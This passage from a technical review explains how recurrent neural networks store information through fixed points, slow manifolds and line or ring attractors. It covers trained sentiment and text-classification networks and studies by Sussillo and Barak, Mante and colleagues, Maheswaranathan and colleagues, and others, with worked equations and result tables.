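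In the matching task, the two latent equations show the network's memories as attractors. Without input, the fitted network has four attractors, four saddles and an unstable point at the origin, the same arrangement as two unconnected units that each store one bit. While one of the stimuli is on, only two of the attractors remain. The first stimulus moves the state to an attractor that persists after the stimulus ends, and the second moves it to an attractor that represents "match" or "no match".

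If a fitted network's units are piecewise linear, an exact search can list its fixed points. The fixed points of any fitted network are only predictions about the original network until someone finds matching points there.

Tasks that need more memory led to higher ranks. When a network had to report the K-th most recent input in a series of binary inputs, the required rank grew linearly with K. Valente and colleagues argue that storing K bits should require a rank of at least K. Results from Beiran and colleagues suggest that storage alone does not require this, since a rank-one network with enough populations could have 2ᴷ attractors on a line. Such a network would also have to move the state correctly along the line at every input, and training does not seem to find such solutions.

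### What the populations do

The fitted network for the context task has one latent variable, which adds up the evidence for a decision. The network always receives both signals but must respond to only one. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, had found that networks trained at low rank solve such tasks with two populations whose gains change with the context.

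In the latent equation, a signal pushes κ in proportion to the covariance between its input pattern and n, multiplied by the gain of the units involved. If one population carries signal A and another carries signal B, a context cue can suppress signal B by saturating the second population. With erf units, a cue of strength 3 reduces the gain near κ = 0 from 1 to 0.26, so signal B has about a quarter of its former effect.

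Valente and colleagues found the two populations by clustering the weights of the fitted network. Switching off either population impaired the network's performance in one context but not in the other. Because each fitted unit corresponds to a unit in the full-rank network, they could switch off the same units there, and the effect was the same. They could not have made this prediction by inspecting the full-rank network's weights, where the populations were not recognisable.

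They also applied the method to recordings from two macaques performing a similar task. For 727 neurons in one animal and 574 in the other, rank-1 networks reached an R² of 0.66 and 0.57 on held-out conditions, and increasing the rank hardly improved this. Before fitting, they had reduced the activity to 12 principal components and subtracted the part common to all conditions, so the result concerns the differences between conditions in smoothed, averaged data. A single latent variable would not account for all of the neurons' activity.

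The number of latent variables also depends on what the model treats as noise. Pals and colleagues fitted low-rank networks with random fluctuations to one minute of electrical recordings from 64 sites on a human scalp. Three latent variables were enough to match the accuracy of an earlier deterministic model that needed 16. They suspect that the deterministic model had to use complicated chaotic dynamics to generate variation that their model could treat as noise.

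A good fit to the activity can also miss the part that produces the output. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to produce an output that rotates in either direction. When the initial output weights were small, the two largest principal components of the activity reconstructed the output with an R² of 0.99. When the initial weights were large, the same two components gave an R² of 0.005, and a good reconstruction took eight components, even though five contained 90% of the variance. In the network with large initial weights, the largest components rotated in the same direction whichever way the output rotated.

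Fitting by squared error gives the most weight to these large components. A low-rank fit could therefore reproduce most of a network's activity but leave out the small part that produces its answers. One way to check for this is to connect the fitted network to the original readout, as Valente and colleagues did.

### Following a curve instead of a straight line

In a low-rank network without input, the state settles into a flat space, which is a line for rank 1 and a plane for rank 2. In other networks, the slow part of the dynamics may follow a curve or curved surface. *Spectral submanifolds* provide an equation for motion along such a curve or surface. Constructing one means starting at a fixed point, choosing the eigenvectors along which the state decays most slowly or grows, and extending them beyond the region where the linear approximation holds. The extension must be invariant, meaning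 that a state that starts on it stays on it.

The two-variable system used earlier to illustrate the search for fixed points shows how this works:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

It has a saddle at the origin and attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Suppose that the curve leaving the saddle is x₂ = ax₁ + bx₁³ + cx₁⁵. The state stays on it only if dx₂/dt equals the slope of the curve times dx₁/dt. Comparing the coefficients of each power of x₁ gives a = 0.366, b = 0.054 and c = 0.022. Inserting the curve into the first equation leaves one equation in x₁:

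| Highest power kept | Equation for x₁ | Attractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dx₁/dt = 0.366x₁ | none |
| 3 | dx₁/dt = 0.366x₁ − 0.312x₁³ | ±1.08 |
| 5 | dx₁/dt = 0.366x₁ − 0.312x₁³ − 0.032x₁⁵ | ±1.03 |

The linear approximation predicts that x₁ grows forever. Adding two more terms predicts the attractors' positions to within 3% of their true values, ±1, using only information from the saddle.

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a 100-unit network trained on the context task. They estimate the curve and the equation from simulated trajectories instead of deriving the coefficients. With a constant signal, the network has an unstable fixed point between two attractors, one for each decision. A one-variable equation with powers up to the fifth reproduced all three points and reconstructed trajectories with a mean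 error of about 0.03.

The equation shows that a signal can determine the decision by moving the boundary between the basins, not only by pushing the state towards an attractor. One weak signal pushed the state the wrong way along the curve, but the network still decided correctly. The signal had also moved the unstable point, and the boundary with it, so that the starting state was on the correct side.

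Without a signal, the state moves slowly along a similar curve towards a stable fixed point near the origin. Marraffa and colleagues argue that earlier researchers interpreted this slow movement as a line of nearly fixed points.

The method needs a known fixed point and a clear gap between the slow eigenvalues and the rest, so that other disturbances die out before the state has moved far along the curve. A single expansion cannot cover every input, because the fixed point it starts from can disappear as the input changes, so Marraffa and colleagues start from different unstable points for positive and negative signals. Unlike a low-rank fit, the resulting polynomial does not show which connections or populations produce the dynamics.

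### Few latent variables, many dimensions of activity

*High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) presents an exactly solvable network in which two latent variables generate activity with an unlimited number of dimensions. This answers an apparent objection to reducing a network to a few equations, which comes from recordings of thousands of neurons in mouse visual cortex. The neurons' activity does not stay close to any line or plane, and each additional principal component explains a little more of it.

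Each unit has a random angle θᵢ on a circle, and the weight from unit j to unit i is proportional to cos(θᵢ − θⱼ − 45°). The addition formula for the cosine splits this into two products, so the matrix has rank 2 and the state is

xᵢ = κ₁ cos θᵢ + κ₂ sin θᵢ

A unit's output is 1 if xᵢ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. In a very large network with weights of a suitable strength, the distance ρ of (κ₁, κ₂) from the origin follows dρ/dt = 1 − ρ, and the polar angle changes at the rate 1/ρ. The latent variables therefore end up circling the origin at distance 1, with one turn every 2π units of time.

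The state x stays in a plane, but the outputs occupy many more dimensions. Each unit is on for half of every turn and off for the other half, so its output is a square wave. A square wave is a sum of infinitely many sine waves, at 1, 3, 5 and so on cycles per turn, and each frequency adds two dimensions to the activity. The first two dimensions contain 81% of the variance and the first four contain 90%, but reaching 99% takes about 40. Counting the principal components of the outputs alone would therefore not reveal that the state has only two dimensions.

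The model proves that high-dimensional activity is compatible with a few latent equations. It does not show that a given brain area or trained network works this way, and the principal components alone cannot decide the matter. Schmutz and colleagues conjecture a formula for how fast the variances of successive components fall when d latent variables drive units that respond as max(x, 0)ᵖ. The n-th variance is proportional to n^(−α), with

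α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1)

An exponent of 2 could come from two latent variables and units that switch on abruptly (p = 0), or from four latent variables and units with a linear response above threshold (p = 1). Simulations agree with the formula, but no one has proved it yet.

To estimate d from recordings, they trained a model to predict 1,000 neurons from 500 others through a small number of latent variables, followed by one simple nonlinearity per neuron. They compared it with a purely linear model and counted the latent variables that each needed to reach 95% of the explainable variance:

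| Mouse visual cortex | Nonlinear model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

The linear model's lower number of dimensions for natural images is misleading, because the model explained less of the variance overall. The nonlinearity accounts for much of the apparent dimensionality for gratings but not for natural images. Schmutz and colleagues caution, however, that a larger data set or a different model might still reveal a smaller number for natural images.

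Even a small number of latent variables does not show that they follow an equation of their own. Responses to gratings may need few variables simply because a grating has few properties. The model also predicts the activity of neurons from that of other neurons, without testing whether the latent variables determine their own future. A fixed-point analysis requires that they do, because a memory has to sustain itself after the stimulus is gone.

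## Slow points and line attractors

Isolated attractors can store one of several items, such as a setting of three bits, but not a quantity that varies continuously, such as the direction an animal is facing. A network with eight attractors would eventually round every direction to one of eight. To store any direction, a network needs a continuous line of fixed points, one for each value. If states near the line flow back to it, it is called a *line attractor*.

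### One eigenvalue near zero

Let a(s) be the fixed point that stores the value s. The velocity is zero at every point of the line, so F(a(s)) = 0 for all s. Differentiating with respect to s gives

M a′(s) = 0

where M is the Jacobian. The direction along the line, a′(s), is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. In discrete time, the condition a(s) = F(a(s)) gives M a′(s) = a′(s), so the eigenvalue is 1. These are the marginal cases that the Hartman–Grobman theorem excludes. All the other eigenvalues have to be stable, or the line would not attract.

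Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and no negative activity is a fixed point. All four entries of the Jacobian are −1, so the eigenvalues are 0 along (1, −1) and −2 along (1, 1). If an input moves the state from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.4), the network returns to (0.7, 0.3), but if the input moves it to (0.8, 0.2), it stays there. The network therefore adds up the components of its inputs along the line, so a line attractor can accumulate evidence as well as store a value.

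In a trained network, the eigenvalue along the line is almost never exactly 0. If it is a small negative number λ, a displacement along the line decays to 37% of its size after 1/|λ| units of time, the time constant of that mode. For λ = −0.01, the time constant is 100 units, or one second if a unit is 10 milliseconds. In discrete time, where λ is slightly below 1 instead, the time constant is −1/ln λ steps, or about 100 for λ = 0.99. Whether −0.01 is close enough to 0 depends on the task, because the stored value loses 5% over a delay of 5 units and 95% over a delay of 300.

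### Fixed points that have vanished

A network can also store something temporarily in a region where it has no fixed point at all. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a second two-variable system:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

At a fixed point, x₁ = x₂, and substituting this into the first equation gives (x₁ − ½)² = −a. If a is negative, there are two fixed points, an attractor and a saddle. They merge at a = 0 and vanish when a is positive.

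For small positive a, the state still slows down where they used to be. At (½, ½ + a/2), both velocities are −a/2, and q has a local minimum of a²/4. The Jacobian there is

| | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of x₁ | −1 | 1 |
| Velocity of x₂ | 1 | −1 |

and its eigenvalues are 0 along (1, 1) and −2 along (1, −1). (The preprint prints the second as −√2, which is a mistake.) Trajectories from a large area therefore converge quickly on one path and then drift slowly along it.

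Once x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, their average y follows dy/dt ≈ −½[(y − ½)² + a]. Integrating this shows that the state takes about 2π/√a to pass the slow point, which is 63 units of time for a = 0.01 and 630 for a = 0.0001. If the task lasts 10 units of time, the state can stay near the slow point almost as if it were a fixed point. The slow fading of memories in Clark's overloaded networks is a similar effect in many dimensions.

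Sussillo and Barak use a linear approximation at a slow point if the linear term is larger than both the remaining velocity and the quadratic term. Across the path in this example, with a = 0.01, that holds for displacements between about 0.0035 and 4. Along the path the linear term is zero, so a linear model has to include the remaining velocity at the slow point xₛ:

dε/dt = Mε + F(xₛ)

In their trained networks this constant turned out to be negligible, but they kept it for correctness.

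### A network that stores two quantities

Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. Each pulse lasted one second and had a random value between −1 and 1. A second input signalled when a pulse was present, and 5 to 30 seconds passed between pulses. The network has to store two numbers, so a designer might give it a plane of fixed points.

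Training produced an approximate version of this. The search found a curved two-dimensional sheet of slow points, each with two eigenvalues close to zero and 98 modes that decay quickly. Only two points on the sheet were fixed to within numerical accuracy. One attracts along both directions of the sheet and the other is a saddle. When Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds from points on the sheet, these two points shaped how its state drifted. The drift had little effect over a trial, which lasts about 30 seconds.

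A state with q = 10⁻⁴, the largest value allowed in the plot of the sheet, moves at 0.014 per second and could travel 0.4 in 30 seconds. At q = 10⁻¹⁰, it would travel only 0.0004 in that time.

To test whether the slow points explain the computation, they replaced the network with a set of linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. At every time step, they updated the state using the linear system of the nearest slow point. The full network still processed each one-second pulse, because the pulse is too strong for the linear approximation. Then the full network and the linear version each ran for 20 seconds.

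At each new pulse, the network has to store the new value as the last pulse and move the previous value into the place of the one before. The mean squared difference between the linear systems and the full network was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the old one. These correspond to typical errors of 0.08 and 0.27 for pulses that range from −1 to 1, so the linear systems reproduce the first operation well and the second only roughly. The full network's mean squared error on the task was about 10⁻⁷.

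### Selecting which input to accumulate

The best-known line attractors in a trained network come from Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They trained two macaques to watch a cloud of moving, coloured dots and report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Irrelevant motion still reached the prefrontal cortex, where the decision forms. When it was strong, it changed the activity there more than relevant motion of medium strength did, even though it had almost no effect on the animal's choice.

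"Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex" (Mante et al., 2013) describes a recurrent network trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a field of dots, depending on context. A search for fixed points in each context, with the dots switched off, found a row of points that together approximate a line attractor. Each point has one eigenvalue near zero, and the others are all strongly negative. Only one line exists at a time, depending on the context. Each line has a true attractor at either end, one for each choice, and relevant evidence moves the state along the line towards one of them.

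The line's position does not explain why only one input has a lasting effect. A motion pulse pushed the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. In the motion context the state then moved further in the same direction, while in the colour context it returned to where it started.

To see how this is possible, consider the linear dynamics dε/dt = Mε near the line. Let ρ be the direction of the line, so that Mρ = 0. The matrix also has a *left* eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, a list s with sᵀM = 0. Mante and colleagues call it the *selection vector*. Scale it so that s·ρ = 1. The supplement to Pagan, Tang and colleagues, in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, derives its effect in full, and the main steps are:

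1. After a pulse, s·ε changes at the rate sᵀMε, which is 0. The number s·ε therefore stays constant while the state moves.
2. A brief pulse i shifts the state to ε = i, so this constant is s·i.
3. All the other modes decay, so the state ends on the line at ε = cρ for some number c.
4. Since s·ρ = 1, the constant is also equal to c. The final displacement along the line is therefore s·i.

One of their examples has ρ = (1, 0), s = (1, −1) and i = (1, 0.8). The simplest dynamics with these vectors are

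dε₁/dt = −ε₂
dε₂/dt = −ε₂

The pulse first moves the state 1 unit along the line. As ε₂ decays from 0.8 to 0, it reduces ε₁ from 1 to 0.2. A pulse of (1, 1) would produce no lasting displacement along the line. A pulse of (0, −1) has no component along the line, but eventually moves the state 1 unit along it.

If M is symmetric, as in Hopfield's networks with identical gains, s and ρ point in the same direction and this cannot happen. In the trained network, Mante and colleagues found that the selection vector changed with the context. It aligned with the relevant input and was orthogonal to the irrelevant one all along the line.

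Later work has qualified this explanation. Pagan and colleagues point out that the result depends partly on which variables one linearises. In the standard equation for the activities x, the external input enters as Bu, which is the same in every context. Any context-dependent selection must then appear as a change in the selection vector. One can also write the same network in terms of the units' outputs r:

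dr/dt = −r + φ(Jr + Bu)

The slopes of φ now multiply the external input as well as the connections. The context changes these slopes, so it can also change how strongly an input acts. The 2013 analysis could not have detected this.

With the second form, Pagan and colleagues find that ordinary trained networks still rely mostly on changes in the selection vector. Rank-one networks cannot change theirs. If J = mnᵀ/N, the selection vector is n, and the slopes rescale only the entries of m, so these networks must select by changing the effect of their inputs. The rank-one networks that Valente and colleagues fitted to full-rank networks may therefore match the full-rank networks' activity closely but use a different mechanism.

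The recordings do not show which mechanism the monkeys used. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to the prefrontal activity. A model whose recurrent dynamics changed with the context and one whose inputs changed slightly performed equally well.

Even the existence of a line attractor is uncertain. *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* describes a network with one unit per recorded neuron, trained to reproduce the neurons' activity and the choices. Its fixed points formed a grid for the different stimuli instead of a line. Marraffa and colleagues interpret the slow line in their own trained network as a path to a single stable point.

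### The fine-tuning objection

A line of fixed points requires an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and almost any change in the weights destroys the line. The simplest case is a linear unit that drives itself with strength w, so that dx/dt = −x + wx. The unit can hold any value if w = 1. If its time constant is 10 milliseconds and it must hold a value for about 10 seconds, w must lie within roughly 0.001 of 1. Synapses fluctuate by far more than 0.1%, so critics have long doubted that the brain uses this mechanism.

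The two inhibiting units show what happens to the line. Multiply both inhibitory connections by a common factor:

| Strength of inhibition | Eigenvalue along the line | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.02 | one attractor, at (0.505, 0.505) |
| 1 | 0 | the whole line |
| 1.02 | +0.02 | attractors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a saddle between them |

A 2% change turns a network that can store a quantity into one that can store only one bit, or nothing. But the time constant along the former line attractor is 50 units of time, while disturbances across it decay within a few units, so the three networks behave practically the same on a short task.

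Ságodi and colleagues argue that this is generally true, based on a theorem by Fenichel. The theorem applies to a smooth system with a bounded continuum of fixed points that attracts nearby states along all other directions at a rate clearly different from zero. If the change to the system is small enough, a *slow manifold* of the same shape (a line, ring or surface) remains very close to the original and still attracts nearby states. States on the manifold stay on it, except possibly at its ends, and the smaller the change, the more slowly they move.

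Conversely, if an attracting slow manifold of this kind has a top speed of η, then some change to the dynamics no larger than η provably turns it into an exact continuum of fixed points. The top speed therefore measures how far a network is from a true line attractor.

It also limits the error of the memory. If x(t, x₀) is the state at time t after a start at x₀, then

average of |x(t, x₀) − x₀| over the manifold ≤ t × (top speed on the manifold)

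A state cannot travel farther than its top speed multiplied by the elapsed time, which puts a bound on the error. With the inhibition at 0.98, the top speed is 0.0143, at the ends of the line. After 10 units of time the bound is 0.143, about a tenth of the line's length, and the average error is 0.065. After 100 units the bound reaches the line's full length, so it no longer rules out any position on the line.

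Sussillo and Barak had already seen this kind of gradual damage when they added random noise to the recurrent weights of their moving-average network. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.006, the output visibly drifted between pulses. The sheet of slow points was still in about the same place, but q had increased everywhere on it and one fixed point now lay off the sheet. The network kept its memory but lost most of its precision. The mean squared error averaged less than 0.01, which is small compared with the pulses but far above the original 10⁻⁷.

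The bound covers only drift, not noise in the activity. Nothing pushes the state back along a perfect line attractor, so random disturbances along the line add up, and the standard deviation of the accumulated error grows with the square root of time. Breaking the line into many weak attractors can help a memory as well as harm it, because separate attractors resist small disturbances but round the stored value to the nearest attractor.

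### Rings from symmetric connections

The theorem explains why an approximate continuum can survive, but not why a network would have one in the first place. In designed networks the usual reason is symmetry. (This is a symmetry between units, not the condition Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ in Hopfield's energy argument.)

Di Bernardo, Valente and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping manifolds in equivariant recurrent neural networks*, begin with the classic *ring model* of an animal's sense of direction. Each unit has an angle θᵢ, and the weight between two units depends only on the difference between their angles:

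Jᵢⱼ = c(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Let S be the operation that shifts a pattern of activity around the ring by some angle. Shifting the activity shifts the input each unit receives by the same angle, because the weights depend only on differences. If 𝓕(x) is the list of these inputs, then 𝓕(Sx) = S𝓕(x). A fixed point x* satisfies x* = 𝓕(x*), so

𝓕(Sx*) = S𝓕(x*) = Sx*

and the shifted pattern is also a fixed point. If the activity has a bump at one angle, every shifted bump is therefore a fixed point too. In the limit of infinitely many units, these fixed points form a continuous ring. The Jacobians at any two of them have the same eigenvalues, and one eigenvalue is zero, along the ring.

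For tanh units with weights (2g/N) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), the ring appears when g exceeds 1, as the single memory does in the one-pattern Hopfield network. At g = 2, each bump is about 2.3 high.

The same argument works for any group of transformations that can move each unit's label to any other. Di Bernardo and colleagues use it to construct networks whose fixed points form tori and spheres. Symmetry guarantees that fixed points come in such families, but not that they are stable. The same connections can have several families with different dimensions, some stable and others made of saddles, so one still has to compute the eigenvalues to tell them apart.

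In a finite network with N evenly spaced units, the symmetry covers only shifts by multiples of 360/N degrees, so it guarantees N copies of a bump rather than a continuum. Ságodi and colleagues observed this in a standard ring model, where N units gave N stable fixed points on an attracting ring.

They also randomly changed the weights of a six-unit model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, which originally has a continuous hexagon of fixed points. After the changes, between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points remained, but they and the paths between them still formed a closed ring. On such a ring, either attractors and saddles alternate, or there are no fixed points and the state circles forever.

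### How long trained networks remember

Ságodi and colleagues then checked whether training alone produces slow rings. They trained ten networks for each combination of five designs and three sizes, from 64 to 256 units, on two tasks. The networks had to remember the position of a target on a circle in one task and keep track of a direction by adding up turns in the other.

The networks examined in detail had a slow manifold of the right shape, usually a ring on which attractors and saddles alternated, though a few held the angle in slow cycles instead. All of them approximate the same ring attractor, but their number of fixed points varied widely, so the graph comparison that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used for the flip-flop would not apply across them.

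Ságodi and colleagues compared the memory error with the bound on the task of adding up turns. After 256 steps, the length of a training trial, the average error was below the bound. Over much longer times, the error depended more on the number of fixed points and was roughly inversely proportional to it. For example, a ring with ten evenly spaced attractors and saddles halfway between them eventually moves each stored angle to the nearest attractor, which changes it by up to 18 degrees, and by 9 degrees on average. Two networks can therefore perform equally well in training but differ widely in how much they retain later.

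The design of these experiments favours slow manifolds to some extent. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the units during training, which tends to make the manifold attracting, and used a linear readout, which rules out some solutions based on oscillations. They also left out networks with high error.

Slow manifolds appear in networks that store separate items as well. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to compare two noisy patterns separated by a delay. They stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network run on without input:

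| Where the network went | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| It stayed at a fixed point that stored the first pattern | 703 |
| It drifted to a different fixed point, the same one for every pattern | 534 |
| It entered a repeating cycle | 182 |
| It went to a fixed point or a cycle, depending on the pattern | 105 |

In the second group, each network approaches only one fixed point, which stores nothing. Many of the fixed point's eigenvalues are close to zero, so the state approaches it slowly, and the readout can use the state's path to determine which pattern came first. Someone who looked only at the attractors could wrongly conclude that these networks have no memory.

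In one of the two largest groups, networks stored patterns at fixed points and were unaffected when the delay was five times as long as in training. In the other, networks used slow manifolds and worked up to about twice the training delay, then gradually lost the pattern. But the slow-manifold networks tolerated much more noise added to the first pattern, even noise with more than ten times the variance of the pattern itself. In the fixed-point networks, even moderate noise could push the state into the wrong basin, where it settled on the wrong memory.

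The noise was present only while the network received the pattern, so the experiment shows that slow manifolds help a network take in a noisy pattern, but not that they protect a memory during the delay. The proportions in the table depend on the training setup. Ghazizadeh and Ching trained each network to keep one weighted sum of its activity constant during the delay, and the initial strength of the random feedback connections largely determined the outcome. Strong feedback tended to produce stored fixed points, while weak feedback produced only slow manifolds and cycles.

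## Results in networks trained on text and images

In most of the experiments so far, researchers designed the task and so knew roughly what a network would have to remember. Networks trained on reviews, voice commands or photographs are harder to analyse because nobody knows in advance which quantities matter. Researchers have applied fixed-point analysis to such networks since at least 2019, mostly to ones that classify text.

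### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks to classify text as positive or negative. They used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On each dataset they trained a plain recurrent network and three gated ones: an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and an update-gate network. Each network reads one word at a time, and a weighted sum of its final state determines the classification.

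They set the input to zero, minimised q starting from states that the networks had visited, and found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. These points lie along a nearly straight curve, so the networks have an approximate line attractor. They averaged q over units and accepted points with q below 10⁻⁸, where a typical unit changes by less than 10⁻⁴ per word. At that rate, it would move by less than 0.02 over a Yelp review of average length, about 175 words.

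In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest mode at these points has a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two have time constants of about 100. By the end of an average review, about 84% of a displacement caused by the first word remains along the slowest mode, and about 17% remains along each of the next two.

The linear approximation also shows what each word does. Let x be the input for one word and D the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to the input. The word shifts the state by about Dx. After k more words, the slowest mode has kept

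λᵏ(s·Dx)ρ

Here ρ is the direction of the line, λ is the eigenvalue close to 1, and s is the corresponding left eigenvector, which Mante and colleagues called the selection vector. Since λᵏ stays close to 1, a word's effect depends little on where in the review it occurs. s·Dx has one sign for positive words, such as "great", the opposite sign for negative words, such as "horrible", and is close to zero for neutral words. This holds all along the line, so the network keeps an approximate running total of positive and negative words.

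A bag-of-words classifier, a much simpler model, does the same thing. It gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. It scored 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.8% for the best recurrent network, and 88.5% on IMDB, higher than any of the four recurrent networks. The line attractor can therefore account for most of the networks' accuracy, but not for the gated networks' advantage on Yelp.

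The linear approximations reproduced single steps fairly well. Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted each next state using the approximation around the nearest fixed point, with an error of around 10%. However, they measured the error relative to the size of the whole state, not the size of the change. If a word moves the state only slightly, predicting no change at all would also give a small error.

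Errors in the linear approximation built up over many steps, and the trajectories diverged. The linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original, whereas a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse. A linear model can evidently do most of the task, so the poor result comes from errors in the approximation rather than a need for nonlinear dynamics.

The line appeared in nearly all combinations of design and dataset. One exception was the plain network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

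### How "not" changes the next word

Adding up a weight for each word gives the wrong sentiment for "not bad." The 2019 analysis left open how the gated networks handle such phrases, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied this in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They first confirmed that word order matters by shuffling the words of the test reviews, which lowered the accuracy of their best network, a GRU trained on Yelp, by about 4%.

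The next experiment used an artificial language in which words have values from −2 to 2. One modifier doubles the value of the next word, like "extremely", and another reverses the values of the next four, like "not". Networks trained on this language again added up the values along a line attractor. The modifiers pushed the state off the line, where the same word has a different effect, and the state stayed there for as long as the modifier applied.

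A model with two variables shows how this can work. Let y be the position along the line and z the displacement from it, and suppose that a word of value v changes y by

v(1 − 2z)

On the line, z is 0 and "good" adds its normal value of 1. If "not" sets z to 1, "good" adds −1 instead. If "extremely" sets z to −½, "good" adds 2. The modifier only has to move the state, because the network's nonlinear response makes the value a word adds depend on z. As z decays, words return to their normal values.

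Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for modifiers in the Yelp network by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changes the matrix D for the word that follows. The largest changes came from words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and from less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning". Two directions contained 96% of the variance in the states that modifiers produce, with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other.

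The displacement decayed with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. Three words after a modifier, about a third of the displacement remains in the first direction and about half in the second. Unlike in the two-variable model, each word has its own sensitivity to the displacement. The word "stars" responds only to the direction that decays faster, which suits phrases such as "zero stars" and "five stars".

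The first two principal components of the activity leave out these excursions, as they do in the flip-flop networks. The fixed points do not show how negation works either, because negation depends on how the network responds to input when its state is away from those points.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found causal evidence that the network uses this mechanism by removing the state's component in a three-dimensional modifier subspace after every word. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when they shuffled the words, while removing the component in three random directions had a negligible effect.

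Context also had two smaller effects. The network starts away from the line, in a state that acts like an intensifier, so the first words of a review count for more. Removing this effect lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 reviews. The last words also count for more, because part of their effect has not yet decayed when the review ends. Adding 50 blank inputs to let it decay lowered accuracy by only 0.05%.

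As a final test, they added these effects to the bag-of-words model. The extended model has modifiers whose influence fades exponentially, and separate weights for words that follow a modifier or stand near the beginning or end:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Bag of words with context effects | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

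On Yelp, the extended model recovers 90% of the best network's advantage over the original bag of words. On IMDB, it beats the GRU but recovers only about 60% of the LSTM's advantage. The extended model's weights were trained from scratch rather than taken from the network, so its success shows that such a mechanism is nearly sufficient for Yelp. The removal experiment is better evidence that the network uses this mechanism.

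### More than two categories

A classifier with two categories needs one running total. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied what happens with more categories by training gated networks on news articles, encyclopedia entries, star ratings and emotion labels.

For N mutually exclusive categories, such as "sports" and "business", the networks used N − 1 running totals. N − 1 are enough because adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, and N scores have N − 1 independent differences.

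With three categories, the approximate fixed points form a triangle. In an idealised version, a word for each category pushes the state towards one corner:

- category 1: (1, 0)
- category 2: (−½, 0.87)
- category 3: (−½, −0.87)

These pushes add up to zero, so a text with three words for category 1 and one for each of the others ends at (2, 0), the same point as a text with only two words for category 1. The network keeps the balance of evidence between the categories but not the total amount.

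Aitken and colleagues tested this with an artificial language of up to 10 categories. With N categories, more than 95% of the variance in the networks' states lay in N − 1 dimensions, and the states filled an approximately regular simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron. Networks trained on three categories of news articles also had a triangle of slow points, though a less symmetric one, and those trained on four had a tetrahedron. At the slow points of a three-category network, two modes lasted about as long as a document, while the others decayed within a few words.

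Other kinds of labels gave other shapes:

| Task | What the network tracks | Slow points |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | one balance | line |
| N exclusive categories | N − 1 relative scores | simplex with N corners |
| Three or five star ratings | roughly, sentiment and intensity | plane |
| N labels that can occur together | N separate scores | N-dimensional cube |

The plane for star ratings is surprising because the ratings have a natural order, so one number could represent them. A line would be enough even with a linear readout. For example, if y is the position on the line and the scores for "bad", "neutral" and "good" are −y, 1 and y, then "neutral" has the highest score whenever y is between −1 and 1.

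In the trained networks, "okay" pushes the state towards three stars, and "horrible" has a different effect from several uses of "poor". If the state could move only along a line, evidence for a middling review could only cancel other evidence. Networks trained on artificial reviews reproduced the behaviour of those trained on real reviews well when words differed in both sentiment and intensity, but not when they differed only in sentiment.

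To study labels that can occur together, Aitken and colleagues used texts tagged with emotions. With two labels, "admiration" and "approval", they found two slow modes, as expected for two independent yes-or-no decisions. The match with their artificial data depended on balancing the examples, because some emotions are much rarer than others.

They could also predict the dimension without looking at the network. They counted how often each word occurs in each category, arranged the counts in a matrix, and computed its singular value decomposition. The number of large singular values matched the number of dimensions the network used. This prediction is stronger evidence than a description after the fact, because the word counts contain no information about the network.

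The prediction has limits, since a strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions and a weak one could increase it. Aitken and colleagues also point out that networks cannot do language modelling or translation by adding up evidence alone, though they expect it to be one part of the computation in these harder tasks.

### Seven intents with three to five attractors

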